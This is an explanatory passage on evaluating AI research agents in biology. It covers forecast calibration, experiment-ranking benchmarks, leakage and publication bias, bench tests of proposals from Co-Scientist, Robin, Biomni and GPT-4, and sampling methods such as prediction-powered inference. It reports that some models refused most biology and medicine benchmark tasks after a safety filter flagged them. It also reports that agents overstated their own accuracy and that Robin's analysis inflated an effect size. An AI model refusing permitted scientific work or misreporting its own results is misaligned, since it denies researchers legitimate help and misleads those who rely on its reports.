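A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose four forecasters each estimate the probability that each of ten compounds will reduce fat in liver cells. A laboratory then tests the compounds, and five of them do. The last column is the Brier score from the section on expert review (lower is better).

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Compounds that worked | Brier score |
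|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for five compounds, 20% for the other five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.16 |
| B | 60% for the same first five, 40% for the others | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.20 |
| C | 50% for all ten | 5 of ten | 0.25 |
| D | 90% for all ten | 5 of ten | 0.41 |

A and C are both calibrated, but only A helps the laboratory choose, because C gives every compound the same chance. B separates the compounds as well as A does but is underconfident, and D is overconfident. An evaluator who has past results can correct B by reading its 60% as 80%, but can't correct C this way because its forecasts don't distinguish between compounds.

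*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 96,000 sequences of published biology results. Models saw the results in a sequence, then gave the probability that a hypothesis was true. They were underconfident, like B, and their Brier scores were about as poor as those of a forecaster who, like C, always gives the average rate. Training the models with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities improved both their calibration and their ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

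### Newer agents ranking real experiments

Agents with more tools do better than chance but are still often wrong. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recent models in thirteen set-ups, with GPT-6 Astra run at two levels of effort. In each task, the agent reads a description of a group of real experiments, such as tests of several antibody variants, and predicts how they rank by measured outcome. It has up to eight hours and can search the web and run scientific software.

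The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. If *d* is the gap between an item's predicted and actual rank, and there are *n* items without ties, then

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

If an agent ranks four compounds correctly except that it swaps the best two, those two are each one rank off, so it scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score on 100 tasks from published studies, 0.478, after an adjustment for the different tasks that each model completed. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.431 at medium effort. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long on a typical task, with no detectable improvement in score.

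The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements, so agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right. One cause was that the agents too often predicted simple trends. Among groups of experiments that differed in a condition such as temperature or concentration, the agents ranked a quarter almost exactly in order of that condition, but only 11% of the real results followed that order. The agents could make the same mistake with a dose series on liver cells if a compound reduced fat at low doses but had no effect at high ones.

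These newer agents were also poor at judging how accurate their predictions were. In 63 reports, the agent stated the correlation it expected to achieve. These estimates were 0.20 too high on average, and their correlation with the actual scores was only 0.13.

### Refusals as missing data

Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69, because a safety filter flagged the tasks as a possible biological risk. Both refused every medicine task and most biology and chemistry tasks. Their ranks among the thirteen set-ups depend almost entirely on how the evaluator counts these refusals. The column that counts refusals as 0 is calculated from the averages on answered tasks.

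| Average score | Refusal counts as −1 | Refusal counts as 0 | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | −0.54 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort (no refusals) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Counting a refusal as −1 is too harsh, because a random ranking would earn 0 on average. Leaving refusals out is fair only if the model would have done about as well on the tasks it refused as on those it answered. Tu and colleagues checked whether the refused tasks were harder, and the other eleven set-ups scored about the same on them as on the rest. But the model that refused them could still be weaker on those tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 answered only four of the 20 biology tasks and averaged 0.185, so its first place is no evidence that it predicts biology well. GPT-6 Astra answered all 20 at medium effort and averaged 0.384.

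How to count refusals depends on the purpose. A laboratory that wants help gets nothing from a refusal and can reasonably treat it as a failure. A safety evaluator may want to know what a model could do if somebody got past its filter, and counting refusals as failures would make a capable model look weak. Evaluators should publish the share of tasks refused next to the score, together with results on the tasks that every model answered. This study had only 28 such tasks, 20 of them in materials science.

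Refusals also affected BenchBench-Cloning. Gemini 4 Argon refused in 104 of its 500 attempts to write protocols, and these counted as failures. Leaving them out would raise its pass rate from 15.2% to about 19% and its rank from fifth to second. Claude Mythos 5.1, a second grader for the design tasks, declined to mark 63 of 450 answers. Its reported agreement with the original outcomes (a kappa of 0.76) therefore covers only the answers it marked.

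### Leakage

A hidden result tests prediction only if the model hasn't already seen it. *Leakage* happens when the answer reaches the model through its training data, a web search or a clue in the question. To limit this, Sehwag and colleagues used only papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025 and turned off web search. The date limit works only for models whose training data ends before the papers came out. A model trained in late 2026 may have had them in its training data, so a high score on the same 405 questions could come from memory.

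Tu and colleagues allowed web searches but told agents not to look up the results, and checked the records of each run. In 110 of 1,300 runs, a search or other tool returned something that identified the source study. These runs scored slightly higher (by 0.053) than other runs by the same set-ups, but the difference could be due to chance. In 42% of the scored runs, the agent disclosed in its report that it remembered some results, but those runs did not score detectably higher.

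The best protection against agents remembering the answers is to use unpublished results. Tu and colleagues built 16 more tasks from unpublished experiments, and 12 of the 13 agent set-ups still ranked better than chance on them, so memory can't explain all of the agents' success. Accuracy varied across the eight tasks about nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind a coronavirus protein. The average score was between 0.33 and 0.49 on five of them, but zero or slightly below on the other three. Sixteen tasks are too few to show which agent is best on unpublished work.

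### The bias of published results

Published experiments are also an unrepresentative sample, because researchers are more likely to write up a compound that worked than one that did nothing. Suppose 80% of the compounds in published liver-cell studies reduce fat, but only 20% of the untested compounds on a laboratory's shelf would. A model that has learned the published rate will give each new compound an 80% chance. Its Brier score on the shelf compounds would be

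(0.8 × 0.8²) + (0.2 × 0.2²) = 0.52,

compared with 0.16 for someone who always answers 20%. The same model would look well calibrated on a test built from published papers.

Tu and colleagues reduced this bias by choosing studies that reported measurements for every experiment. This includes conditions that failed within a published study, but not unpublished studies. They also avoided groups with nearly equal results or a simple trend, and picked most of the public tasks partly by how difficult they were for GPT-6 Astra. The scores are therefore useful for comparing agents but don't estimate how often an agent would be right about a laboratory's next experiment. Laboratory notebooks are a better source for that estimate because they include failures.

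Some published results are also wrong. If a model predicts that a compound does nothing, and the paper reports an effect that other laboratories can't reproduce, the test marks the prediction wrong even though it is probably right.

### Forecasting a result and designing a test

An agent that forecasts results well may still choose poor experiments. Suppose a biologist knows that compound X reduces fat in liver cells and has two equally likely explanations: X makes the cells burn more fat, or it stops them from taking in the fatty acid. Repeating the dye test will very probably show the same drop whichever explanation is right. A model can forecast that result with 95% confidence, but the experiment won't help the biologist decide between the explanations.

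The biologist could instead measure how much fatty acid enters the cells. Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing reduced uptake if X blocks it, and a 10% chance if X works by burning fat. The overall chance of seeing reduced uptake is then 50%, so nobody can forecast the result better than a coin toss. But if uptake does fall, the probability that X blocks it rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / ((0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1)) = 0.90.

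The experiment with the less predictable result is far more useful, but only if the competing explanations predict different results. A broken instrument's random readings are just as hard to predict, but they don't help distinguish between the explanations.

Forecasting still helps with design, because the biologist needed to know what each explanation predicted. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of machine learning research, notes that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome can skip it and spend the budget on uncertain ones. In biology, Igoe and colleagues found that their trained forecaster, Ibis0, was 2.5 times as efficient as the best leading general model at selecting experiments one after another. But selecting an experiment is easier than inventing one. SciPredict and the Science Prediction Universe both supply the experiment, so neither can show whether an agent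 would have thought of measuring uptake.

### Experiments on a computer model

Simulated biology lets an agent choose its own experiments while the evaluator still knows the right answer. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses published computer models of processes such as cell signalling and metabolism. Each model lists molecules and the reactions between them, but the agent sees only the molecules. The agent sets the starting amounts, and the simulator calculates how every concentration changes over time. After at most 20 rounds of experiments and analysis, the agent has to propose the missing reactions.

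In this test, the agent's choice of experiments matters. Suppose an enzyme speeds up the conversion of molecule A into B without being used up. In a single run, A falls and B rises while the enzyme stays level, so the enzyme may seem irrelevant. If the agent doubles the amount of enzyme and changes nothing else, B rises faster, which makes the enzyme's role clear.

Duan and colleagues tested six models on 137 small systems, each with fewer than ten reactions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, recovering about 32% of the reactions on average, but only 17% when it also had to identify molecules, such as enzymes, that affect a reaction without being consumed. All the models did worse on more complex systems. The models also often proposed reactions that fitted the data they had collected but gave wrong predictions for new starting amounts. A grader looking only at the original data would miss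 this fault. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do much better.

In the simulation, the agent sees the concentration of every molecule, which a laboratory can rarely measure, but it can change only the starting amounts. Duan and colleagues replaced the molecules' names with random codes so that agents couldn't recall the published model. This also stops agents from using what biologists know about those molecules, so the test measures reasoning from data more than biological judgement. The answer key is a simplified model of a cell, so an agent that recovered every reaction in it could still be wrong about a real cell.

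## What plans carried out at the bench show

Laboratories have tested some proposals from research agents. Papers on Google's Co-Scientist and on Robin, an agent from the research organisation FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, and one on Biomni followed in *Science* in July. GPT-4, an older model, proposed pairs of drugs, which Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues tested on breast cancer cells in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025). According to Nature Asia, the Co-Scientist and Robin teams both stress that they built their systems to work with scientists. In most of these projects, people helped choose which ideas to test, so a success rate means little without knowing how many ideas there were and who chose among them.

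| Test | Ideas on the list | Who chose | What worked | Compared with | Tests of ideas passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with earlier evidence | 30 | Oncologists picked 5 | 3 of 5 | No other set of drugs | None reported |
| Co-Scientist, new leukaemia drugs | A ranked list | Experts took the top 3 with no earlier data | 1 of 3 | No other set of drugs | None reported |
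| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 15 | Experts picked 3 | 2 of 3 | Two targets chosen by a scientist (neither worked) | None reported |
| Robin, first round of eye drugs | 30 | A model's ranking (top 5) | At least 1 of 5 | Cells given only solvent | None reported |
| Biomni, cloning | 1 | A scientist set the task | 1 of 1 | Nothing | Not applicable |
| GPT-4, breast cancer drug pairs | 12 | Nobody (all 12 tested) | 5 of 12 | Pairs of cancer drugs and pairs expected to do nothing | None passed over |

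### Co-Scientist's ratings

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament that gives Co-Scientist's ideas their Elo ratings. The system compares highly rated ideas in simulated debates of several turns, and compares lower-rated ones more quickly.

Gottweis and colleagues checked whether a higher rating meant a better answer by giving the system questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They sorted the responses into bands of 50 rating points and calculated the share of correct responses in each. Accuracy tended to rise with the rating, and the top-rated response was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

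This is good evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary. But these questions already had answers, which a model might recognise from its training data, whereas there is no published answer for the effect of a drug that nobody has tried on leukaemia cells. The 78.4% also doesn't show how much the ranking improved accuracy, because that depends on how often a randomly chosen response to the same question was right.

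For open research problems, Gottweis and colleagues could compare the Elo ratings only with experts' opinions. On 15 problems set by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's ideas earned higher Elo ratings than the experts' own best guesses and other models' answers. The experts then ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 of the problems, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Four equally good systems would each average about 2.5, and with only 11 problems, a gap of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Gottweis and colleagues also warn that the Elo rating may favour qualities that have little to do with accuracy or with what scientists want.

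### Drugs for leukaemia

Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) gives the same count for the version of the study in *Nature*.

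These drugs were fairly likely to work, because earlier laboratory evidence already pointed to them and the oncologists favoured ones that act on several processes leukaemia cells depend on. The oncologists therefore deserve as much credit for the successes as Co-Scientist does.

In a second, harder test, experts went down a new ranked list and took the first three drugs for which they could find no earlier data on this leukaemia. Two did not work. The third, KIRA6, inhibited all three types of leukaemia cell tested, although one type needed about 60 times the concentration that another did. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that, in the *Nature* paper, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells.

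That selectivity matters because many compounds kill cells in a dish. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues found that 12 of 18 drugs, none of them developed for cancer, were toxic to breast cancer cells, though only six were toxic below the highest dose. Gottweis and colleagues don't report testing randomly chosen approved drugs for comparison, so three out of five may be far above the usual rate for leukaemia cells, or not much above it.

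### A contest with a scientist

The liver fibrosis study did compare drug targets from Co-Scientist's hypotheses with targets picked by a scientist. Co-Scientist suggested preventing fibrosis (scarring) with drugs that act on epigenetic regulators, proteins that affect which genes a cell uses without changing its DNA sequence. Experts chose three of its 15 top-ranked hypotheses, which led to three target proteins. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, picked two other epigenetic targets from the literature.

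In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested all five targets on miniature livers grown from human stem cells. They added a protein that causes scarring and measured the glow of the collagen-producing cells. Counting cells with a second stain served the same purpose as the toxicity check in the liver-cell plan.

Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked scarring without harming the cells. The drug against the third didn't reduce scarring and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's targets worked.

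Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) highlights this result, and it is a good one for Co-Scientist, but the contest was tiny. If all five targets had been equally promising and two of them happened to work, both would have been Co-Scientist's with probability

(3/5) × (2/4) = 0.3.

Peltz is also only one scientist. One of his targets had looked promising in two mouse studies, so the miniature livers may have missed an effect that occurs in a whole animal.

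The success rate also depends on whether we count targets or drugs. Guan and colleagues tried three drugs against one of Co-Scientist's targets, and all three worked. Co-Scientist therefore succeeded on two out of three targets but four out of five drugs. Counting targets is fairer because the three drugs tested the same idea.

Co-Scientist's other biological test needed no new experiment. Researchers asked it why certain pieces of DNA that move between bacteria turn up in so many species, a question they had already answered in unpublished work. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts. The match is impressive, but this hidden-result test had only one question, chosen by people who knew the answer.

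### Robin's eye drugs

In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a model's ranking to choose what to test first, so their study depends more directly on a score. They asked the Robin system for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed ten disease mechanisms with a laboratory test for each, and a model grader ranked them. The top-ranked idea was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then listed 30 drugs that might do this, the grader compared 300 randomly chosen pairs of them, and the researchers tested the top five.

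The grader agreed well with experts. On average, 7.25 of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than double the overlap expected by chance. It was also more consistent than the experts, giving the same verdict on a repeated comparison 88% of the time, compared with their 61%. Some of the agreement may come from the grader's instructions, which Ghareeb and colleagues had another model write from experts' comparisons. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that the ranking predicted what the cells would do.

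One of the five drugs, Y-27632, made the cells take up more debris, an effect that a paper in Robin's literature search had already reported in human eye cells. Clinical Laboratory International summarises a commentary in which Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine says that the confirmed hypotheses from Robin and Co-Scientist mostly recombine published facts. Recombination can still be valuable. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had used this class of drug's effect on debris as a reason to propose it for dry macular degeneration.

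After seeing the first results, Robin proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan. The size of its effect is less clear. Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase in debris uptake, but a human analysis of the experiment found only a 1.75-fold increase. The figure in *Nature* is 1.89-fold. All three are increases, but anyone using such a result to check a plan-quality score would have to decide which analysis to trust.

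Ripasudil also had an advantage over Y-27632 because the researchers used it at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, although both drugs block the same enzyme. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses. A reader of the plan could have caught this problem, because a dose series is the kind of item a rubric includes.

The researchers also departed from Robin's proposal by feeding the cells fluorescent beads instead of fragments of light-sensing cells, because they had the beads available. Robin wrote only outlines, so the researchers had to work out the full protocol, and the experiment's success depended partly on their skill.

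### A cloning protocol from Biomni

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Biomni*, scored one set of plans and carried out a different plan. For the scoring, the Biomni agent, Claude 3.7, a trainee and a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years of experience each wrote protocols for ten cloning tasks. Expert reviewers scored the protocols without knowing who wrote them. Biomni's protocols matched the postdoctoral researcher's in accuracy and completeness, while the trainee's often had gaps.

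For the laboratory test, a scientist gave Biomni the separate task of inserting the sequence for a gene-editing guide into a carrier molecule. The scientist followed Biomni's protocol exactly. Bacterial colonies grew by the next day, and the two that the scientist sequenced contained the right DNA.

This was a stricter test of the text than Robin's, because nobody had to fill in missing steps. But two colonies from one experiment count as one success, and the method is routine. Huang and colleagues report no bench test of the ten scored tasks. The trainee's protocols might have worked too, in which case the lower marks reviewers gave them would have been a poor guide to the result.

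Even when a Biomni protocol works, the agent's other output still needs checking. The medical reference service epocrates notes that Biomni can produce plausible but wrong results, so a scientist has to verify them. Huang and colleagues' paper may contain an example. Biomni's analysis of wearable-sensor data reported that one person's temperature rose by 15.56°C after eating, which almost certainly reflects a problem with the sensor or the data.

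### Twelve drug pairs

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would harm breast cancer cells but spare normal breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, and the researchers tested them all. Their synergy score was positive if a pair had a larger effect than the stronger of its two drugs alone.

Five pairs had positive scores, and three beat both positive controls, which were pairs of established cancer drugs that GPT-4 had also chosen. Those controls were not very demanding, since they scored 1.02 and −2.59. GPT-4 had named two other pairs that it expected to do nothing, and 11 of its 12 proposals scored higher than both, which suggests that it wasn't choosing drugs at random.

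The researchers later retested three of the five successful pairs, and all three scores stayed positive. They didn't retest the top pair, itraconazole (an antifungal) with atenolol (a blood pressure drug), so its score of 4.83 is less certain.

GPT-4 gave a wrong reason for that pair, that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes as it does in fungi. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues point out that the drug works in fungi by blocking production of a molecule that human cells don't make. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether mammalian cells make it, GPT-4 correctly answered no. A careful grader would have marked the proposal down for this error, even though it went on to score best in the lab.

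### Systems that revise their plans

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more drug pairs. GPT-4 seemed to use the summary, as it built three of its four new pairs around disulfiram, the drug that had been most toxic to the cancer cells. Three of the four new pairs had positive scores, compared with five of the first 12, but a split at least this favourable would occur about 28% of the time if the feedback had made no difference. GPT-4's final round of suggestions included a pair that had already failed.

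*Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a longer loop that OpenAI ran with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 tried to improve a common cloning method whose two main steps are joining pieces of DNA and getting the product into bacteria. In each of five rounds, it proposed eight to ten versions of the joining step. Scientists tested them, 44 in total, and gave GPT-5 the best results before the next round. For the second step, GPT-5 proposed 13 protocols in a single batch and received no feedback.

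The best joining reaction was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one, and the best protocol for the second step was 36 times as efficient. Together they produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. Most of the improvement came from the second step, which had no feedback, although the scientists still had to test 13 protocols to find the best one.

The scientists first tested each version in a single run. When they retested the top eight joining reactions, many of the gains shrank. OpenAI suggests that one family of reactions was sensitive to small differences in handling, so a lucky run could carry it into the next round. Some shrinkage is also normal when people pick the best of many noisy measurements. The final figures are more trustworthy because they come from three independent repeats.

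The scientists also tested GPT-5's explanation for why its joining reaction worked better. GPT-5 had added two proteins, one to untangle the loose ends of the DNA and one to help matching ends find each other. The reaction did worse than the standard method with only one of the proteins, but better with both. This is stronger evidence than the improvement alone, because it shows that the gain didn't come only from the changes in temperature and timing.

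A loop can succeed even when its individual plans are poor. Suppose that each plan has a 10% chance of beating the standard method and that the system learns nothing from its results. The chance that at least one of 44 independent plans succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99,

but the chance that the first plan succeeds is still 10%. The success of a loop depends on how many attempts it gets and how well people run and measure the experiments, as well as on the quality of the plans. For cloning, where one cycle takes a day or two, a laboratory may reasonably care only about the final method. The first plan matters much more in an animal study that takes months.

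Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have automated more of the research loop. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system that combines language models, automated reasoning and a laboratory robot to study brewer's yeast. The system identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and uses them to refine its understanding. Ross King, the senior researcher on both this project and the breast cancer study, says people are still needed to set priorities and judge the wider significance of the results. Wik doesn't report how many hypotheses the system tested or how many failed, so the announcement is evidence that such a loop can produce discoveries, but not of how often it does.

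Feedback can also improve a plan before the experiment begins. In the robot test from *ABC-Bench*, the most frequent errors were wrong names for laboratory equipment and faulty commands, and the model fixed them after seeing the error messages once. Those messages were about the code rather than the biology, and the model had the kit manufacturer's instructions. The three successful runs therefore show that a model can turn a known protocol into robot code that works at the bench, but they show little about whether it can design an experiment.

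### The missing half of the table

These projects show that some AI proposals work. Co-Scientist found a compound that kills leukaemia cells and, as far as is known, had not been tried against them before. GPT-5 devised a new way to join DNA.

Whether a score can separate the good proposals from the bad ones is a different question. The first leukaemia test can serve as an example, with the oncologists' choice treated as a high score:

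| | Worked | Did not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High score (chosen)** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Low score (passed over)** | ? | ? | 25 |

The top row gives a success rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Predictive validity depends on the difference between the two rows, and the bottom row is empty. The published results are compatible with very different values for it:

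| Passed-over drugs that would have worked | Success rate among them | Correlation between score and success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 25 | 8% | 0.52 |
| 15 of 25 | 60% | 0 |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | −0.18 |

In the first case the oncologists chose very well, in the second they did no better than chance, and in the third they did worse. Nobody can tell which case is closest to the truth without testing some of the other 25 drugs. The same problem applies to Co-Scientist's own ranking, because all 30 drugs came from the top of its list. It also applies to Robin's ranking, because Ghareeb and colleagues don't compare its top five drugs with a sample of the 25 ranked below them.

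Researchers could partly fill the gap with results from earlier screens of approved drugs on the same cells. If only 5% of the drugs in such a screen had worked, three successes out of five would be impressive. But the doses and the definition of success would have to match. The comparison would also evaluate only the selection process as a whole, without showing whether higher-ranked drugs did better than lower-ranked ones.

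The liver fibrosis study doesn't fill the gap either, because it compared Co-Scientist's targets with ones Peltz chose, not with ideas that Co-Scientist had ranked low. This comparison helps show whether Co-Scientist chooses better than a scientist, but an agent with a useless ranking could still beat a scientist if most of its ideas were good.

Whole projects can also be missing from the published record. Gottweis and colleagues analysed Co-Scientist's ratings on 203 research goals but report laboratory results for only a few problems. Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin generate hypotheses for ten more diseases and report no tests of them. A team may never publish if all the ideas it favours fail, so success rates in published papers are probably higher than the true rates.

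The breast cancer data can fill all four cells because Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested every pair. Two of GPT-4's pairs relied on the mistaken idea about itraconazole. Three others relied on effects that make little sense for breast cells in a dish: less stomach acid, less reabsorption of sodium (which happens in the kidney) and less overstimulation of nerve cells. Sorting the pairs by whether their reasons have one of these faults gives a complete table:

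| | Positive synergy | No positive synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No such fault** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Faulty reason** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Pairs with better reasons succeeded only slightly more often than the others (43% versus 40%). Twelve pairs are far too few to show that reasons don't matter, and anyone who sorts them now can see the results first, which could bias the sorting. The OpenAI project could provide a larger and fairer comparison, because its scientists have results for 57 protocols, including the failures, and graders who haven't seen those results could still score the protocols.

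## How a few experiments can calibrate many scores

A laboratory can fill in the missing row of that table by running only a sample of the plans its agents write. The sample needs to include low-scoring plans, and the laboratory needs a sound way to apply the results to the rest.

### A study that would measure a score's value

The evaluator first fixes the rubric, grading model and prompt for the whole study. The evaluator also writes down what will count as success, for example that the experiment gives a clear answer or that it supports the hypothesis. If the evaluator chose between these after seeing the results, they could pick whichever one the score happened to predict.

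The grader then scores a large pool of plans. The evaluator sorts the plans into high, middle and low score bands and picks the same number at random from each band. A simple random sample would also work, but it would contain few plans with very high or very low scores if most scores are close together. Sampling the bands equally makes a difference between them easier to detect, but the evaluator then has to weight each band by its share of the pool when estimating an average or a correlation for the whole pool.

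The researchers running the experiments shouldn't see the scores, because someone who knows that a plan scored 9 out of 10 may try harder to rescue it when the cells start dying. They should run the plans in random order, so that the high-scoring ones don't all get the freshest cells. The study also needs a rule about changes to the plans, because if a researcher adds a missing control to a weak plan, the result no longer reflects the plan as written.

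Finally, the researchers record failures of execution separately from refuted hypotheses. These invented results show why:

| | High-scoring plans | Low-scoring plans |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failed | 6 | 15 |
| Clear answer, hypothesis refuted | 15 | 9 |
| Clear answer, hypothesis supported | 9 | 6 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** |

High-scoring plans gave a clear answer 80% of the time and low-scoring plans only 50%. Among the plans that gave a clear answer, the hypothesis held up about equally often (38% for high-scoring plans and 40% for low-scoring ones). The overall rates of supported hypotheses, 30% and 20%, therefore differ only because more of the high-scoring plans gave a clear answer. A laboratory could use this score to avoid wasting bench time, but not to choose between hypotheses.

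### How many experiments it takes

Small studies of this kind give very vague answers. To put an interval around a correlation *r* from *n* plans, statisticians usually convert it to

*z* = arctanh(*r*), with a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3),

and convert the ends of the interval back afterwards. With 20 experiments and an observed correlation of 0.3, *z* is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.24, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. The score could be useless or very good.

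The same conversion gives the number of plans needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of *r* at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* ≈ 3 + (2.8 / arctanh(*r*))².

| True correlation | Experiments needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 780 |
| 0.2 | about 190 |
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.5 | about 29 |

These figures count only experiments that produce an outcome. If the outcome of interest is whether the hypothesis is true, and a quarter of the runs fail in the lab, the laboratory has to start about 113 plans to get 85 results. That is a lot of work, but OpenAI's cloning project tested 57 protocols, so it should be feasible for quick methods.

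### Correcting 1,000 predictions with 50 experiments

A laboratory may only want to know what share of an agent's plans would succeed. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) estimates such averages by combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, refined the method, which Angelopoulos and others had introduced earlier the same year. For experimental plans it would work like this:

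1. A model predicts each plan's chance of success. Across 1,000 plans, the average prediction is 0.62.
2. The laboratory picks 50 of the plans at random and runs them. Twelve succeed, a rate of 0.24.
3. The evaluator looks up the predictions for those 50 plans, which average 0.60. The model was therefore too optimistic by 0.36.
4. The evaluator applies that correction to the whole pool:

0.62 + (0.24 − 0.60) = 0.26.

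The model's predictions were badly wrong, but the estimate is sound because the experiments measured the error. The 50 experiments alone would have given 0.24, which is also an unbiased estimate. PPI adds a small adjustment because the sampled plans happened to have slightly lower predictions, on average, than the pool.

How much that adjustment helps depends on how well the predictions track the outcomes. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the effective sample size, which is the number of measurements that would be equally informative without any predictions. If the laboratory runs *n* of *N* plans, and predictions and outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, then

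effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*)).

| Correlation between prediction and outcome | What 50 experiments out of 1,000 plans are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 217 |

Arawjo's simulations of model graders and human marks suggest aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and abandoning the model's scores if it is below 0.2. The same arithmetic applies when experiments replace the human marks. A plan score with the 0.29 correlation from BIABench and scBench-Long would save about four experiments out of 50. So for now, a laboratory will learn about its agent's success rate mostly from the experiments themselves.

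A poor set of predictions can even do harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the original version of PPI can give wider intervals than the measurements alone. Their remedy is to multiply the adjustment by a weight, λ, which the method estimates from the data:

estimate = 0.24 + λ(0.62 − 0.60).

A weight of 1 gives the original answer of 0.26, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictions and gives 0.24.

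Combining a few human labels with many automatic scores can give a worse estimate than using the labels alone. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used 100 human labels and an automatic evaluator's raw scores to estimate how often people preferred various language models' answers. The original prediction-powered method had a mean squared error almost 350 times that of the labels alone. Rescaling the scores to fit the labels fixed the problem, but the result was only 2.4% better than ignoring the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected model grader beats human labels alone only under some conditions.

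Very small samples are risky even with a weight, because the laboratory has to estimate the weight too. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items for each system and gives no corrected statistics for fewer than 15.

### Why the sample must be random

The correction works because the 50 plans represent the other 950. It fails if the laboratory runs only the plans it likes best. Suppose the true success rates in the pool are as follows:

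| Band | Share of the pool | Average prediction | True success rate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Middle | 60% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Low | 20% | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| **All plans** | **100%** | **0.62** | **0.26** | **0.36** |

If the laboratory runs 50 plans from the high band, about 18 will succeed. The corrected estimate for the pool is then

0.62 + (0.36 − 0.90) = 0.08,

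less than a third of the true rate. The model is most overoptimistic about its favourite plans, and the evaluator has subtracted that large error from every plan. Leaving out the correction doesn't help, because the raw success rate of 0.36 is too high. More experiments on top plans would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Sampling from all three bands solves the problem if the evaluator weights each band by its share of the pool. The average overestimate is then

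(0.2 × 0.54) + (0.6 × 0.37) + (0.2 × 0.15) = 0.36,

which gives the right answer of 0.26.

The laboratory still can't use the average to decide which plans to run. It needs to know whether plans in the high band do better than those in the low one, and detecting a difference between 36% and 19% with 80% power takes a little over 100 plans in each band. Fifty experiments can give a rough estimate of how good an agent's plans are overall but leave open whether the score helps in choosing among them.

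### When a better score means a worse outcome

Medical researchers have long used faster or less expensive measurements in place of the outcomes patients care about. A *surrogate endpoint* is a substitute of this kind, such as a change in blood pressure used in place of survival.

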